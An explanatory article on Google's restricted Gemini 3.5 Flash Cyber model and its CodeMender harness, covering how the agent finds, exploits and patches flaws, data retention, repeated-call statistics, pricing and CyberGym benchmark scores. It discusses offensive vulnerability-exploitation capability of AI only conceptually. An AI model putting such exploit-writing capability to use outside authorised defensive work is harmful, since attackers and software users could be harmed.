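# Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber: Google's restricted model for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities

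## What Google announced in July 2026 and why

Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber (Flash Cyber for short) is a large language model that Google trained to find security flaws in software, confirm that they are real, and write code to fix them. Google announced it on 21 July 2026 as a specialised version of Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general-purpose model. Only governments and "trusted partners" can use it, and only through CodeMender, Google's code security agent. A successor, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, followed in September 2026 together with the Fairwind Program, which *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) describes as a limited-access scheme for the same kinds of user.

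Nearly all the public evidence about Flash Cyber's ability comes from Google. The company has published a score on the public CyberGym benchmark, results from private tests on codebases such as Chrome, and its own teams' accounts of flaws the model found. The Next Web's *Google shipped three cheap Gemini models and a Mythos rival* (2026) cautioned on launch day that no outsider had yet checked the benchmark figures. Outside evaluators have tested some of Flash Cyber's competitors, which allows an indirect comparison at best.

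### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use to make the software do something its owner did not intend. For example, a hypothetical photo-sharing server sets aside 64 bytes of memory for each picture's caption. Each upload begins with the caption's length, and the server copies that many bytes into memory without checking that they fit. Ordinary captions fit, but a 200-byte caption overwrites the next 136 bytes of memory. If those bytes held the address of the next instruction the program will run, the sender of the caption now controls that address.

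The vulnerability is the missing check, and the exploit is the 200-byte caption, arranged so that the false address lands in the right spot and sends the program to instructions the attacker chose. Anyone who can upload a picture can do this from anywhere, so security engineers would call it remote code execution, one of the most serious kinds of flaw. Operating systems make such attacks harder, for instance by placing code at unpredictable addresses, so an attacker who can crash a program often still has a good deal of work to do before taking it over. The patch is one line that rejects any caption longer than 64 bytes. Most of the work is finding where that line belongs in a program that may have millions of lines.

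Popa and Flynn (2026), in *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber*, say Google restricted the model because it is dual use, meaning that the same abilities serve attackers and defenders. Both need to find a flaw, such as a missing check, and then prove that an outsider can reach it, since many apparent flaws turn out to be harmless. The best proof is an input that triggers the flaw. Their work differs only at the end, when defenders write a patch and attackers use the exploit. In one example from the announcement, Flash Cyber found a memory flaw in one of Google's production services and then produced a working exploit. Google could not simply train the model not to write exploits, because CodeMender relies on them to rule out false alarms.

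Even knowing only that a flaw exists is now useful to an attacker. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes someone whose AI agents found a flaw before the public patch, starting from only a rough idea of what it concerned. Open-source projects usually rely on an embargo, a period in which maintainers keep the details private while they prepare a fix. Simon Willison, whom Schneier also quotes, thinks embargoes may not work when flaws can be found this quickly.

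### Three models on one day

Google announced Flash Cyber alongside two general-purpose models in *Introducing Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, and 3.5 Flash Cyber*. Anyone could use the other two the same day. Developers pay for such models by the token, a fragment of text about as long as a short word, with separate rates for input and output.

| Model | Purpose | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Status on 21 July 2026 |
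|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Coding, office work, agents | $1.50 / $7.50 | Open to all |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | High-volume, simple tasks | $0.30 / $2.50 | Open to all |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber | Finding and fixing vulnerabilities | Not published | "Soon", for governments and trusted partners |
| Gemini 3.5 Pro | Flagship | Not published | In testing with partners |

"Flash" is Google's fast, low-cost tier. Flash models are less capable than the Pro models above them, but they are faster and cheap enough that a customer can afford to call them many times. Flash Cyber is based on 3.5 Flash, which 3.6 Flash replaced on the day of the announcement.

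Google made Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber by fine-tuning an existing model, whose billions of internal numbers already encoded a general command of language and code. Fine-tuning adjusts those numbers by training the model further on a narrower set of examples. This costs far less than training a new model and keeps most of the general competence, though a model can get worse at tasks outside the new material. Popa and Flynn report that Flash Cyber finds, validates and patches vulnerabilities more effectively than the mainline Flash models.

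Popa and Flynn give a technical reason for specialising a light model instead of a large one. Deep flaws lie among an enormous number of possible routes through a program, and many cheap calls to a quick model can cover more of those routes than one expensive call to a big model. The state of Google's product line may also have influenced the choice. 3.5 Pro was late. The Next Web recalled that Google had promised it for June, and Axios' *Google releases series of new cheaper Gemini models* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that it was months behind schedule. Work on Gemini 4 had only reached pre-training, the first and longest stage of building a model. Google published nothing to indicate that the delay shaped the security model, and the technical argument is reasonable on its own.

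The press compared Flash Cyber with Mythos, Anthropic's restricted line of models with strong hacking ability. Anthropic introduced the line with Mythos Preview in April 2026 and followed it with Mythos 5 in June. The Next Web reported that Mythos costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, nearly seven times what Google charges for 3.6 Flash.

On 21 July, customers could try a preview of CodeMender running on Google's generally available models. Google had not yet opened Flash Cyber to its pilot users, and the announcement said only that this would happen "soon". Two days later, TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) noted that CodeMender's documentation listed three Gemini models and that Flash Cyber was not among them.

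### The stated reason, and what Mandiant's figure adds

Google justifies the model in both launch posts by arguing that AI now finds vulnerabilities faster than defenders can fix them, but neither post includes a figure to support this. TechRepublic's coverage of the launch cited one from *M-Trends 2026*, the annual report of Google's incident-response firm Mandiant. Mandiant's summary of the report (Kutscher, 2026) gives an estimated mean time to exploit of minus seven days for 2025.

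Time to exploit is the number of days from the release of a patch to the first known attack on the flaw it fixes, and it is negative if the attack came first. The average fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus one in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* gives averages of 32 days for 2021 and 2022 and five days for 2023.

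The average of minus seven days combines flaws exploited before a patch was released with flaws exploited afterward. For example, if attackers exploit two flaws 30 days before the patch and a third 39 days after it, the mean is minus seven days. Mandiant calls the early cases zero-days and the late ones n-days. *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024) counts 97 zero-days and 41 n-days among the 138 exploited vulnerabilities disclosed in 2023 that Mandiant studied. The average therefore depends on the proportion of zero-days as well as on how quickly attackers act, and it excludes flaws that nobody exploited. The dates are also uncertain, because first exploitation often goes undisclosed or happens before anyone notices, as Google Cloud analysts warned in an earlier study. This would make the true average even lower.

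The time-to-exploit figure supports part of Google's case. If attackers often exploit a flaw before a patch exists, installing patches promptly will not stop them, and the code's owner does better to find the flaw first. But the figure does not measure the time between learning of a flaw and fixing it, so it does not support the claim that flaws are found faster than they are fixed. If such a backlog exists, a tool that only found flaws would add to it, which is a good reason for Google to have trained the model to write patches as well.

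The figure also does not show that AI is the cause. Most of the fall, from 63 days to five, had happened by 2023, before language models could do much work of this kind. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not regard 2025 as "the year where breaches were the direct result of AI", and traces the great majority of successful intrusions to human and systemic failures. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) attributes 32% of initial infections in 2025 to exploits, the most common route for the sixth year in a row. About two thirds of intrusions began another way, such as through a persuasive phone call or an earlier break-in, and better code would have done little to prevent most of those. The three flaws Mandiant's investigators saw most often were in server products from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft. A code scanner would have helped there only if the vendors themselves had run it,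 so a lot depends on whether such vendors are among the "trusted partners".

Later evidence supports Google's argument more strongly. TechRepublic mentions a zero-day exploit, made with AI assistance, that Google documented in May 2026. On 30 September, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) reported that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery* (Kovacs, 2026), an account of the same study, adds that the flaws AI finds are more likely to permit remote code execution. The trend therefore looks real, and more clearly so than from the 2025 data alone. However, Google has a strong interest in this conclusion because it owns Mandiant, employs the threat analysts and sells the remedy. The case that Schneier relays comes from outside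 the company, but it is only one case.

### Intended uses

Popa and Flynn name three settings for using the model, and in each, the price and speed of a Flash model matter more than in a one-off audit.

One is scanning large codebases with many code paths. A code path is one possible sequence of steps through a program. In the photo server, a caption might arrive from the website, a phone app or a tool that imports old albums, and perhaps only the import tool lacks the length check. A scanner that checks only the first two paths would miss the flaw.

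Another use is commit scanning. Programmers add to a shared codebase in small recorded changes called commits, and a large project may receive hundreds a day. A model that checks each commit can catch a flaw before it reaches users, but the owner pays for every check, so a scanner that is affordable once a year may be far too expensive to run on every commit. The third use is the review before a product launch, when a team may have to skip a slow check because the date is fixed. When Google announced Flash Cyber, it was already running the model on the code of Chrome, Android, Cloud, Ads and YouTube.

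### What Google disclosed about training

Popa and Flynn name two collections of real flaws, OSV.dev and the results of OSS-Fuzz. OSV.dev is a public database, run by Google, of more than 700,000 vulnerabilities in open-source software. OSS-Fuzz is a Google service that tests open-source programs by fuzzing, or feeding them huge numbers of malformed inputs and recording the ones that make them malfunction. Google has more than ten years of OSS-Fuzz results.

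OSV and OSS-Fuzz overlap. When Google (2021) launched OSV, the database held thousands of vulnerabilities from some 380 projects that used OSS-Fuzz, and OSV's *Data sources* still lists OSS-Fuzz beside newer contributors such as GitHub's advisory database. OSV's records are well suited to training a model. Security Affairs reported at the time of the launch that OSV identifies the exact commits that introduced and fixed each vulnerability. Where that information exists, a trainer has both the faulty code and a repair that the maintainers accepted.

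How Google used this material is less clear. Popa and Flynn write that the two collections "help us identify the most high quality vulnerabilities", which suggests that Google selected from them rather than training on all 700,000 entries. They add that the approach goes beyond synthetic examples, which are flaws invented for practice. Google's models learn to use standard security tools, read through projects the size of Chromium (the open-source code beneath Chrome), and work independently on tasks that take hours.

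Google did not publish the model's size, the number of training examples or the training method. It may have shown the model finished repairs to imitate, let it attempt repairs and rewarded the ones that worked, or done both. On price, Google said only that each token costs less than a larger model's. It also did not give the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, which matters for a program that reads code. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) lists a context window of up to a million tokens and an output of up to 64,000 for the base model. Flash Cyber probably inherits both limits, since fine-tuning does not normally change them, but Google has not confirmed this. The joint launch post refers readers to model cards for 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite, but not for Flash Cyber. Outsiders could not easily measure these things themselves, because Google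 offered access to the model only through CodeMender.

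## How the model works inside CodeMender

CodeMender is Flash Cyber's harness, the software that gives the model its instructions and tools and acts on its answers. The launch post for Flash Cyber explains little about how this works. The fullest account is the documentation for CodeMender's public preview. That preview ran on mainline models, but Google has not described a different sequence of steps for Flash Cyber.

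### Finding, proving and fixing a flaw

A developer runs CodeMender by typing commands. Finding, verifying and fixing each have their own command, so a team can stop after any stage.

The model looks for flaws by reading the code with prompts and tools that direct it toward security problems. In August 2026, Google Cloud's *Scan and verify code vulnerabilities* recommended scanning 10 to 50 files at a time. By November, Google Cloud had made a deep scan the default, which examines each file separately but works on several at once. A team that already has another scanner's list of suspected flaws can import it and skip this stage.

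To verify a suspected flaw, CodeMender builds the program, and the model writes an exploit and runs it. For the photo server described earlier, the model would upload a picture with a 200-byte caption through the import tool and check whether the server crashes. According to Google Cloud's *Manage sessions and export reports*, CodeMender dismisses false alarms and findings that it cannot confirm as exploitable with enough confidence. This keeps the report short, but a real flaw can be dismissed because the model was not good enough to trigger it. A model trained to write exploits should therefore make the most difference at this stage. In its documentation from November, Google recommends using a security model here.

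Google Cloud's *Fix code vulnerabilities and manage diffs* sets out four steps for a fix:

1. The model writes a patch.
2. CodeMender applies it to a copy of the code.
3. CodeMender compiles the copy and runs the project's own tests.
4. CodeMender runs the exploit again to confirm that it now fails.

The last two steps catch different mistakes. A patch that rejected every caption would stop the exploit but break the server, which good project tests should reveal. A patch that rejected only captions of exactly 200 bytes would pass both steps and leave the flaw in place. CodeMender therefore has to find the root cause, which may be far from the crash. *Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025) describes a case in which the crash report pointed to a memory overflow, but the actual mistake was in how the program tracked XML elements. CodeMender also uses a language model to assess whether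 the patched program still behaves as intended. This helps where the tests cover little, though the model's assessment is weaker evidence than a passed test.

Finally, the developer reviews the patch as a list of added and removed lines. Google Cloud's *Protect codebases at machine speed* says that no change enters the repository until a developer has reviewed and approved it. By default, CodeMender asks for approval before it writes to each file, but one option approves all writes in advance, so the amount of human review depends on how the customer sets up the tool.

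### What runs where

The model and the logic that directs it run on Google's servers. A small client program on the customer's machine follows instructions from those servers to read files, build the code, and run tests and exploits.

Google Cloud's *CodeMender overview* says the client sends Google the contents of selected files or parts of them, details of vulnerabilities, proposed patches, command output, and usage data. Google does not receive a full copy of the repository, but a scan of a whole repository presumably sends much of the code in pieces, because the model can only analyse code it receives. Google says it does not train its models on this material.

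Running exploits on a developer's own computer is risky, so CodeMender includes a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and connections a program can use. In August, Google Cloud's *Install and configure the CLI* described the sandbox as off by default, with commands running directly on the machine once the developer confirmed them. By November, Google Cloud had turned it on by default, blocking access to the network and to the usual folders for passwords and keys. A project that downloads components while it builds will fail in this sandbox unless the team downloads them first or allows network access. Google rates the sandbox as weaker protection than a separate virtual machine.

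In August, CodeMender supported C, C++, Go, Java, Python, JavaScript, TypeScript, Rust and Ruby. Google Cloud's *CodeMender overview* from November adds C#, Kotlin and PHP. Users can add other languages by listing their file extensions. Google publishes no evaluations by language and warns that results outside the default list will vary.

### What "zero retention" means

When Google opened the preview, Gerstenhaber and Viernickel promised "zero retention of source code data" (*Now in preview*, 2026). But according to the documentation, Google keeps session data, including pieces of code, for up to seven days.

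Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* reconciles the two. During a scan, Google stores encrypted code snippets, patches and checkpoints so that the scan can resume if interrupted. When the session ends, Google erases the source code within seconds. It deletes the rest of the session record seven days after the session began, or earlier if the customer asks. "Zero retention" therefore applies to code only after the session ends. If a developer pauses a scan and forgets about it, the code can stay on Google's servers for a week.

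Another exception covers suspected abuse. Under Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*, Google may keep a prompt for up to 90 days, and employees may read it, if an automated filter flags it and further investigation seems necessary. These rules cover Google's generative AI services in general, and they seem hard to reconcile with the statement in CodeMender's overview that no Google engineer can read customer data. An agent whose normal work includes writing exploits also seems more likely than most to trigger the filter. Customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt by default, which probably includes many of the governments and large companies that Google had in mind for Flash Cyber.

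### From research project to preview

Google DeepMind introduced CodeMender in October 2025. In the six months before that, it had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects, the largest with 4.5 million lines of code. Human researchers reviewed every patch before submitting it. Google did not say how many patches maintainers rejected or how serious the 72 flaws were.

That version ran on Gemini Deep Think models, which spend a long time reasoning about each problem, and used conventional tools such as debuggers and fuzzers. It also rewrote code that had no known flaw. In libwebp, a widely used image library, CodeMender added annotations that make the compiler insert checks on the size of data. Attackers had used an overflow in libwebp to break into iPhones without the owner tapping anything. Popa and Flynn say the annotations would have made that flaw unexploitable.

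At its I/O conference in May 2026, Google invited selected experts to test CodeMender's API, Field reported in *Google wants to compete with Anthropic's Mythos*. An article reposted by longform.social that month pointed out that Google had released no information on the agent's performance since its launch. The public preview followed on 21 July, and customers could choose between 3.5 Flash (the default), 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash.

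Constellation Research's *Google Cloud launches AI cybersecurity agent CodeMender* reports that Google planned to charge by the token after the preview and to add other companies' models. It also gives figures that were not in the launch posts. Clemens Viernickel, a product director at Google Cloud, told analysts that finding a vulnerability now takes minutes to days, while developing, testing and approving a patch takes 20 to 70 days. If that is right, patching is the bottleneck, and CodeMender can shorten only the development and testing, because the customer's staff must still approve the patch.

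Google's announcement of the preview quotes three customers: Salesforce, Robinhood and Palo Alto Networks. The most specific praise is from Robinhood's head of security operations, who says CodeMender consistently found critical vulnerabilities that the company's other AI tools had missed. None of the three mentions Flash Cyber, which was not part of the preview, so their testimonials are not evidence about it. Neither are the 72 patches, which came from a different kind of model. Viernickel also told the analysts that the agent is better than the model by itself. This is plausible, but it makes Flash Cyber harder to evaluate inside CodeMender, because a good result could be due as much to the harness as to the fine-tuning.

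### Many cheap calls or one expensive call

In October 2025, CodeMender relied on models that reason at length. When it uses Flash Cyber, a lightweight model, it makes several calls, and sub-agents (separate runs of the model) combine their results into one report. For the CyberGym benchmark, Google allowed up to five calls per report.

In the ideal case, the calls are independent. If each call has a 0.2 probability of finding a given bug, all five miss it with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, so at least one finds it with probability of about 0.67. Five calls to the small model would then do better than one call to a large model that finds the bug 60% of the time. But the benefit of each additional call shrinks quickly, from 16 percentage points for the second to 8 for the fifth.

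Researchers measure this effect with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that success rates on hard mathematics and programming tasks can reach nearly 100% with enough attempts.

The calculation fails if the calls tend to miss the same bugs. A figure such as 0.2 is normally an average over many bugs, including some the model finds easily and others it never finds. The table shows the share of bugs found in three hypothetical collections. A single call finds 20% of the bugs in each.

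| Calls | Model finds every bug with probability 0.2 | Model finds half the bugs with probability 0.4, the rest never | Model always finds a fifth of the bugs, the rest never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 32% | 20% |
| 5 | 67% | 46% | 20% |
| 10 | 89% | 50% | 20% |

Real models seem to fall between the extremes. *Blind Spots* (2026) gave small and large models 32 attempts at each of a set of command-line computing tasks. On one set, the small model Tmax-9B solved about 55% of tasks in a single attempt and 84% in 32. The larger GLM-5.2 solved 73% in one attempt, so the small model did outperform a single attempt by the large one when it could try repeatedly, much as Google argues. But if every task had been equally hard and the attempts independent, Tmax-9B would have solved 98% within five attempts. Instead, it failed all 32 attempts on 16% of the tasks. GLM-5.2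 also improved with repetition and was still eight percentage points ahead when both had 32 attempts. These were general computing tasks, and the results may differ for vulnerability searches.

Security work offers some direct evidence of shared failures. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) tested four models in a total of 400 runs against the same vulnerable system and found that each failed in its own way. One small open model, qwen2.5-coder:14b, declared the attack finished too early in 52 runs, typically after breaking into one or two of the services. Calling such a model more times will often repeat the same error. But a low-priced model can still be reliable. Google's Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded completely in 85% of its runs.

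Popa and Flynn acknowledge that basic models can get stuck finding the same issue repeatedly. They present Flash Cyber's training as part of the solution, and in Google's test on the V8 JavaScript engine, Flash Cyber found more distinct issues than its base model in the same number of calls. A harness can also help by sending each call to a different part of the code or by using different models. Viernickel told analysts that different models are strongest on different kinds of vulnerability, which is a reason to combine them.

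### False alarms

Repeated calls also produce more false alarms. Suppose a scanner reads 100 functions, one of which has a flaw, and each call has a 20% chance of finding the flaw and a 10% chance of wrongly flagging each sound function. One call produces about 10 false alarms. Five independent calls raise the chance of finding the flaw to 67%, but they produce about 40 false alarms. Reporting only the functions that at least three of the five calls flag would cut the false alarms to about one, but it would also cut the chance of finding the flaw to 6%, which is lower than with a single call.

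Rates this bad occur in practice. In *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025), Semgrep tested two coding agents on 11 large open-source web applications. Claude Code, running on Sonnet 4, found 46 real vulnerabilities, but 86% of its reports were false alarms. Semgrep also reported "a serious problem with consistency". The company sells its own code scanner, and both agents used models that are now well out of date.

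*AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* (Fort, April 2026) makes the best-known case for small models. Fort's company, AISLE, sells a security system that can run on many different models, so it has a stake in the conclusion. AISLE showed eight cheaper models the function containing an overflow in the FreeBSD operating system, one of Mythos Preview's showcase discoveries. All eight spotted the flaw in a single call, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens. On a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, only one of the eight worked out the full chain of errors, and another described the code as robust.

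Fort concludes, like Google, that cheap models can beat expensive ones by searching more widely. But AISLE had already isolated the relevant function, so the models didn't have to search for it. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* makes this objection and adds that the models received hints about what to look for. In a large codebase, finding the right function is much of the work, and CodeMender has to do it without such help.

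In a follow-up test, AISLE gave six models the patched FreeBSD function three times each. Three models reported a vulnerability in the patched code every time, and a fourth did so twice. A majority vote across repeated calls would therefore have confirmed the false alarm for four of the six models. Only one model was right in every run on both the unpatched and patched code.

These results strongly support CodeMender's use of a verification stage. Even repeated voting can fail to remove a false alarm, but an exploit for a nonexistent flaw should fail when it runs. This check lets Google accept a finding from a single model call without passing every false alarm on to the developer. The number of real flaws that reach the report then depends on how often the model both spots a flaw and writes a working exploit for it.

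### What five calls cost

Google has not published a price for Flash Cyber, so other models' prices allow only a rough check of its claim that the model saves money. If every call uses the same number of tokens, five calls to a small model cost less than one call to a large model only when the small model's price per token is less than a fifth of the large model's.

The table assumes that each call reads 100,000 tokens and writes 10,000. The Gemini prices come from Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*, and the Mythos price comes from a report by The Next Web.

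| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | One call | Five calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $1.50 / $9 | $0.24 | $1.20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $2 / $12 | $0.32 | $1.60 |
| Mythos | $10 / $50 | $1.50 | $7.50 |

Five calls to 3.5 Flash cost nearly four times as much as one call to 3.1 Pro, Google's larger model, and only a fifth less than one call to Mythos. That saving disappears if Flash Cyber costs over 25% more than 3.5 Flash. This is quite possible, because Google charges one and a half times the base price for Gemini 3 models that customers fine-tune themselves, though it has not said whether a similar markup applies to Flash Cyber.

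Caching could lower the cost. Google charges a tenth of the normal rate for input it has recently processed and cached, so five calls that read the same code could cost $0.66 instead of $1.20. Calls that read different code would save less money, but their results would be more independent. "Up to five" may also mean that CodeMender often makes fewer calls.

The important figure for a buyer is the cost per bug found. Five calls to the small model cost $1.20 and have a 67% chance of finding the bug, so one call to Mythos would have to find it 84% of the time to match the small model's cost per bug. If the small model cannot find half the bugs, as in the middle column of the earlier table, Mythos would need only 58%. Verification adds to the cost of using either model, because CodeMender has to build the program and attempt an exploit for each suspected flaw. In the example with 100 functions,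 five calls produce about four times as many false alarms to check as one call does.

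## The public benchmark: CyberGym

CyberGym is the only public test on which Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all reported results for their security models. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley built it. Help Net Security's *Google’s Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber becomes a vulnerability hunter* (2026) wrongly credits it to Google's Big Sleep team, which built a separate, private test.

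### How a task works

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi et al., 2025) describes 1,507 tasks, each built around a real vulnerability in one of 188 open-source projects. The vulnerabilities all come from OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service. When OSS-Fuzz finds an input that crashes a program, it saves the input, alerts the maintainers and keeps retesting until the input no longer causes the crash. The Berkeley team searched the commits from the day before the crash stopped for the one that fixed the flaw. This gave them the program just before and just after the fix, along with an input known to trigger the flaw.

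They then used the language model GPT-4.1 to turn the developer's note on each fix into a short description, with a median length of 24 words. They discarded flaws whose notes contained too little information. People checked 300 cases and found this filter to be 96% precise.

In the main version of the test, the agent gets a description of the flaw, the unfixed source code and a working copy of the program. The median project has about 390,000 lines of code. The agent must produce a proof of concept, which here means an input that triggers the flaw. It can try multiple inputs and see how the program responds.

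An automated grader runs the agent's input on the program as it was before the fix and after it. Both versions contain a sanitizer, a set of extra checks that stops the program as soon as it misuses memory. The agent passes only if the old version crashes and the fixed version does not. In the photo server described earlier, a 200-byte caption would pass, because the patched server rejects it. A corrupt picture that crashed the server's thumbnail code would expose a real flaw but still fail, because it would crash the patched server too.

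Wang and colleagues describe one task from start to finish. The target program reads MNG files, an animated image format made up of blocks called chunks. According to the task description, the flaw is in ReadMNGImage, the function that reads these files, and appears when a chunk called mng_LOOP is shorter than five bytes. An agent running GPT-4.1 searched the code for the function and worked out how it handles the chunk. The agent also found a sample MNG file in the project and installed a missing tool to examine it byte by byte. It then built a file with a valid opening and a chunk that was too short. The program did not crash, so the agent added one null byte and tried again. This time the sanitizer reported that the program had read past the end of its memory.

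### What the test leaves out

CyberGym has four levels of difficulty, which differ in how much the agent learns in advance.

| Level | What the agent gets | Situation it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The unfixed code | Searching for unknown flaws |
| 1 | The code and a short description | Reproducing a flaw from a public report |
| 2 | Also a trace of where the program crashes | Working from a complete bug report |
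| 3 | Also the fix and the fixed code | Attacking users who have not installed a patch |

Wang and colleagues' public leaderboard ranks agents on Level 1, which tests whether an agent can reproduce a known flaw when given a description of it. GPT-4.1 solved about 9.4% of the tasks with the description and 3.5% without it. Google did not name the level it used, but it was presumably Level 1, because Google compared its score with others' Level 1 results.

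CyberGym mainly tests validation, the stage between finding and patching at which CodeMender tries to trigger a suspected flaw. The agent only has to cause a crash, not write an exploit that takes control of a system. CyberGym does not score patches. Wang and colleagues leave this to future work because a grader would have to check that a patch preserves everything the program is supposed to do.

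False alarms do not affect the score either. Every task contains a real flaw, so an agent never has to recognise sound code, which several models failed to do in AISLE's follow-up test. Finally, the tasks cover memory errors and similar faults in C and C++ programs, so a high score is weak evidence of how well a model handles the Java, Python and web code that CodeMender also scans.

### The scores

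Google published Flash Cyber's score in a chart, and secondary reports put it at 83.2%. In the accompanying text, Popa and Flynn call the performance "competitive" with that of much larger models. They took the competitors' scores from those companies' own publications.

Anthropic's figures come from its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5. OpenAI announced the full version of its restricted model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, in *Daybreak* (2026), a month before Google's launch. The Decoder's *OpenAI says new GPT-5.5-Cyber outperforms Anthropic's Mythos on cybersecurity benchmark* reports the scores for that model and the general-purpose GPT-5.5. The table converts each percentage into a number of tasks, assuming each company used all 1,507.

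| System | Score | Tasks solved (approx.) | Compared with Flash Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 85.6% | 1,290 | +36 |
| Mythos 5 | 83.8% | 1,263 | +9 |
| Flash Cyber in CodeMender | 83.2% | 1,254 | – |
| Mythos Preview | 83.1% | 1,252 | −2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.8% | 1,233 | −21 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.1% | 1,177 | −77 |

The assumption probably holds for Google, although its post mentions only "hundreds" of vulnerabilities. Berkeley also offers a cheaper subset of 300 tasks, but a single run on it could not produce 83.2%, because solving 249 tasks would give 83.0% and solving 250 would give 83.3%.

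### One final answer, up to five calls

Google's chart labels the score "pass@1", the share of tasks solved when only one final answer per task counts. CodeMender called Flash Cyber up to five times per task and combined the results into a single report, so the label is correct for the agent as a whole.

A pass@5 score would be more generous, because the grader would in effect use the fixed program to pick the best of five answers, whereas CodeMender had to choose one by itself. Wang and colleagues found a similar effect when they ran GPT-4.1 in four harnesses that had similar scores. When they counted a task as solved if any of the four had solved it, the total reached 18.4%, nearly double the best individual score.

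CodeMender would have some basis for choosing an input, because an agent can see whether it crashes the unfixed program. But the agent can't see whether it has triggered the right flaw, which seems to be the main remaining difficulty for strong models. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 caused some kind of crash in 99.4% of the tasks but reproduced the described flaw in only 83.8%. In about 235 of the roughly 244 tasks it failed, it crashed the program, but not in the required way. If five calls produce several different crashes, CodeMender can submit the one that best matches the description, so repeated calls could help even when every call finds a crash.

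The two scores share a label, but they don't compare the models alone because the test setups differed. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 one attempt at each task, while Google used Flash Cyber with CodeMender and allowed up to five calls. Popa and Flynn do not report what Flash Cyber scores with a single call, or what Mythos would score with five.

Scores also depend on how much work an agent can do in a single attempt. In the original experiments, Wang and colleagues stopped most agents after 100 steps, but a developer testing its own model can allow many more. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark from the same group, tested agents on finding, proving and fixing flaws without a description. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 completed 0.4% of the tasks with a budget of $1 per task, 19.2% with $10, and 34.1% with no spending limit.

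### How much the gaps mean

Flash Cyber solved nine fewer tasks than Mythos 5 and 36 fewer than GPT-5.5-Cyber. Chance alone could account for either gap. If the 1,507 tasks are a random sample of all flaws of this type, a score near 83% has a standard error of about one percentage point, or about 15 tasks. Two such scores, measured independently, must differ by more than about 40 tasks to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. In the table, only Opus 4.8 differs from Flash Cyber by that much.

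This calculation is too cautious in one respect. All the systems faced the same tasks, so comparing their results task by task would be more sensitive. For example, if Flash Cyber and GPT-5.5-Cyber had different outcomes on 200 tasks, with GPT-5.5-Cyber solving 118 of them and Flash Cyber the other 82, two equally good systems would rarely produce a split that uneven. Chance could still easily explain a nine-task gap. Google's post gives only totals, so outsiders cannot make this comparison from it.

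Differences between harnesses are a bigger problem than chance. *复旦“白泽”跻身CyberGym榜单全球第二* (江, 2026), an article in China Science Daily, reports that Whitzard, an agent from Fudan University in Shanghai, solved 1,374 tasks (91.2%) using only DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a light Chinese model. According to the article, this is 14.5% above the score DeepSeek reported for the model. If that means percentage points, DeepSeek's score was 76.7%, and the harness and its settings accounted for more than 200 additional solved tasks. The nine-task gap between Flash Cyber and Mythos 5 is negligible by comparison.

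OpenAI's results show that CyberGym can still detect changes in one company's systems. SoftwareReviews' *GPT-5.5-Cyber* describes a chart from OpenAI's announcement of 7 May 2026, in which an early version of GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 81.9%, one or two tasks more than the general-purpose GPT-5.5. OpenAI had presented that version as refusing fewer security requests, which suggests that refusals were not lowering GPT-5.5's score. The full version in June solved about 56 more tasks than the early one, a larger gap than any between Flash Cyber and its two main rivals, though OpenAI may have changed the harness as well as the model.

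The score supports Google's own wording, which is more modest than the headlines about a Mythos rival. An agent built on a light model can reproduce described memory flaws about as often as the strongest restricted models could in mid-2026. Google did not publish the cost of its run, so the score does not show that the agent was cheaper. The Fudan team reported spending less than 5,000 yuan on model calls for its whole run, or about half a US dollar per task.

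### Known bugs in the training data

All of CyberGym's vulnerabilities were public before 2026. Contamination occurs when a test's questions or answers were in a model's training data, so the model can reproduce a solution instead of working one out.

Wang and colleagues checked for contamination by comparing each model's results on flaws disclosed before and after its knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. The two rates were almost the same for three of the four models they tested, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved 11.9% of the older flaws and 12.5% of the newer ones. GPT-4.1 was the exception, dropping from 9.7% to 5.6%. The team concluded that contamination had no significant effect, since even GPT-4.1's drop could easily be chance.

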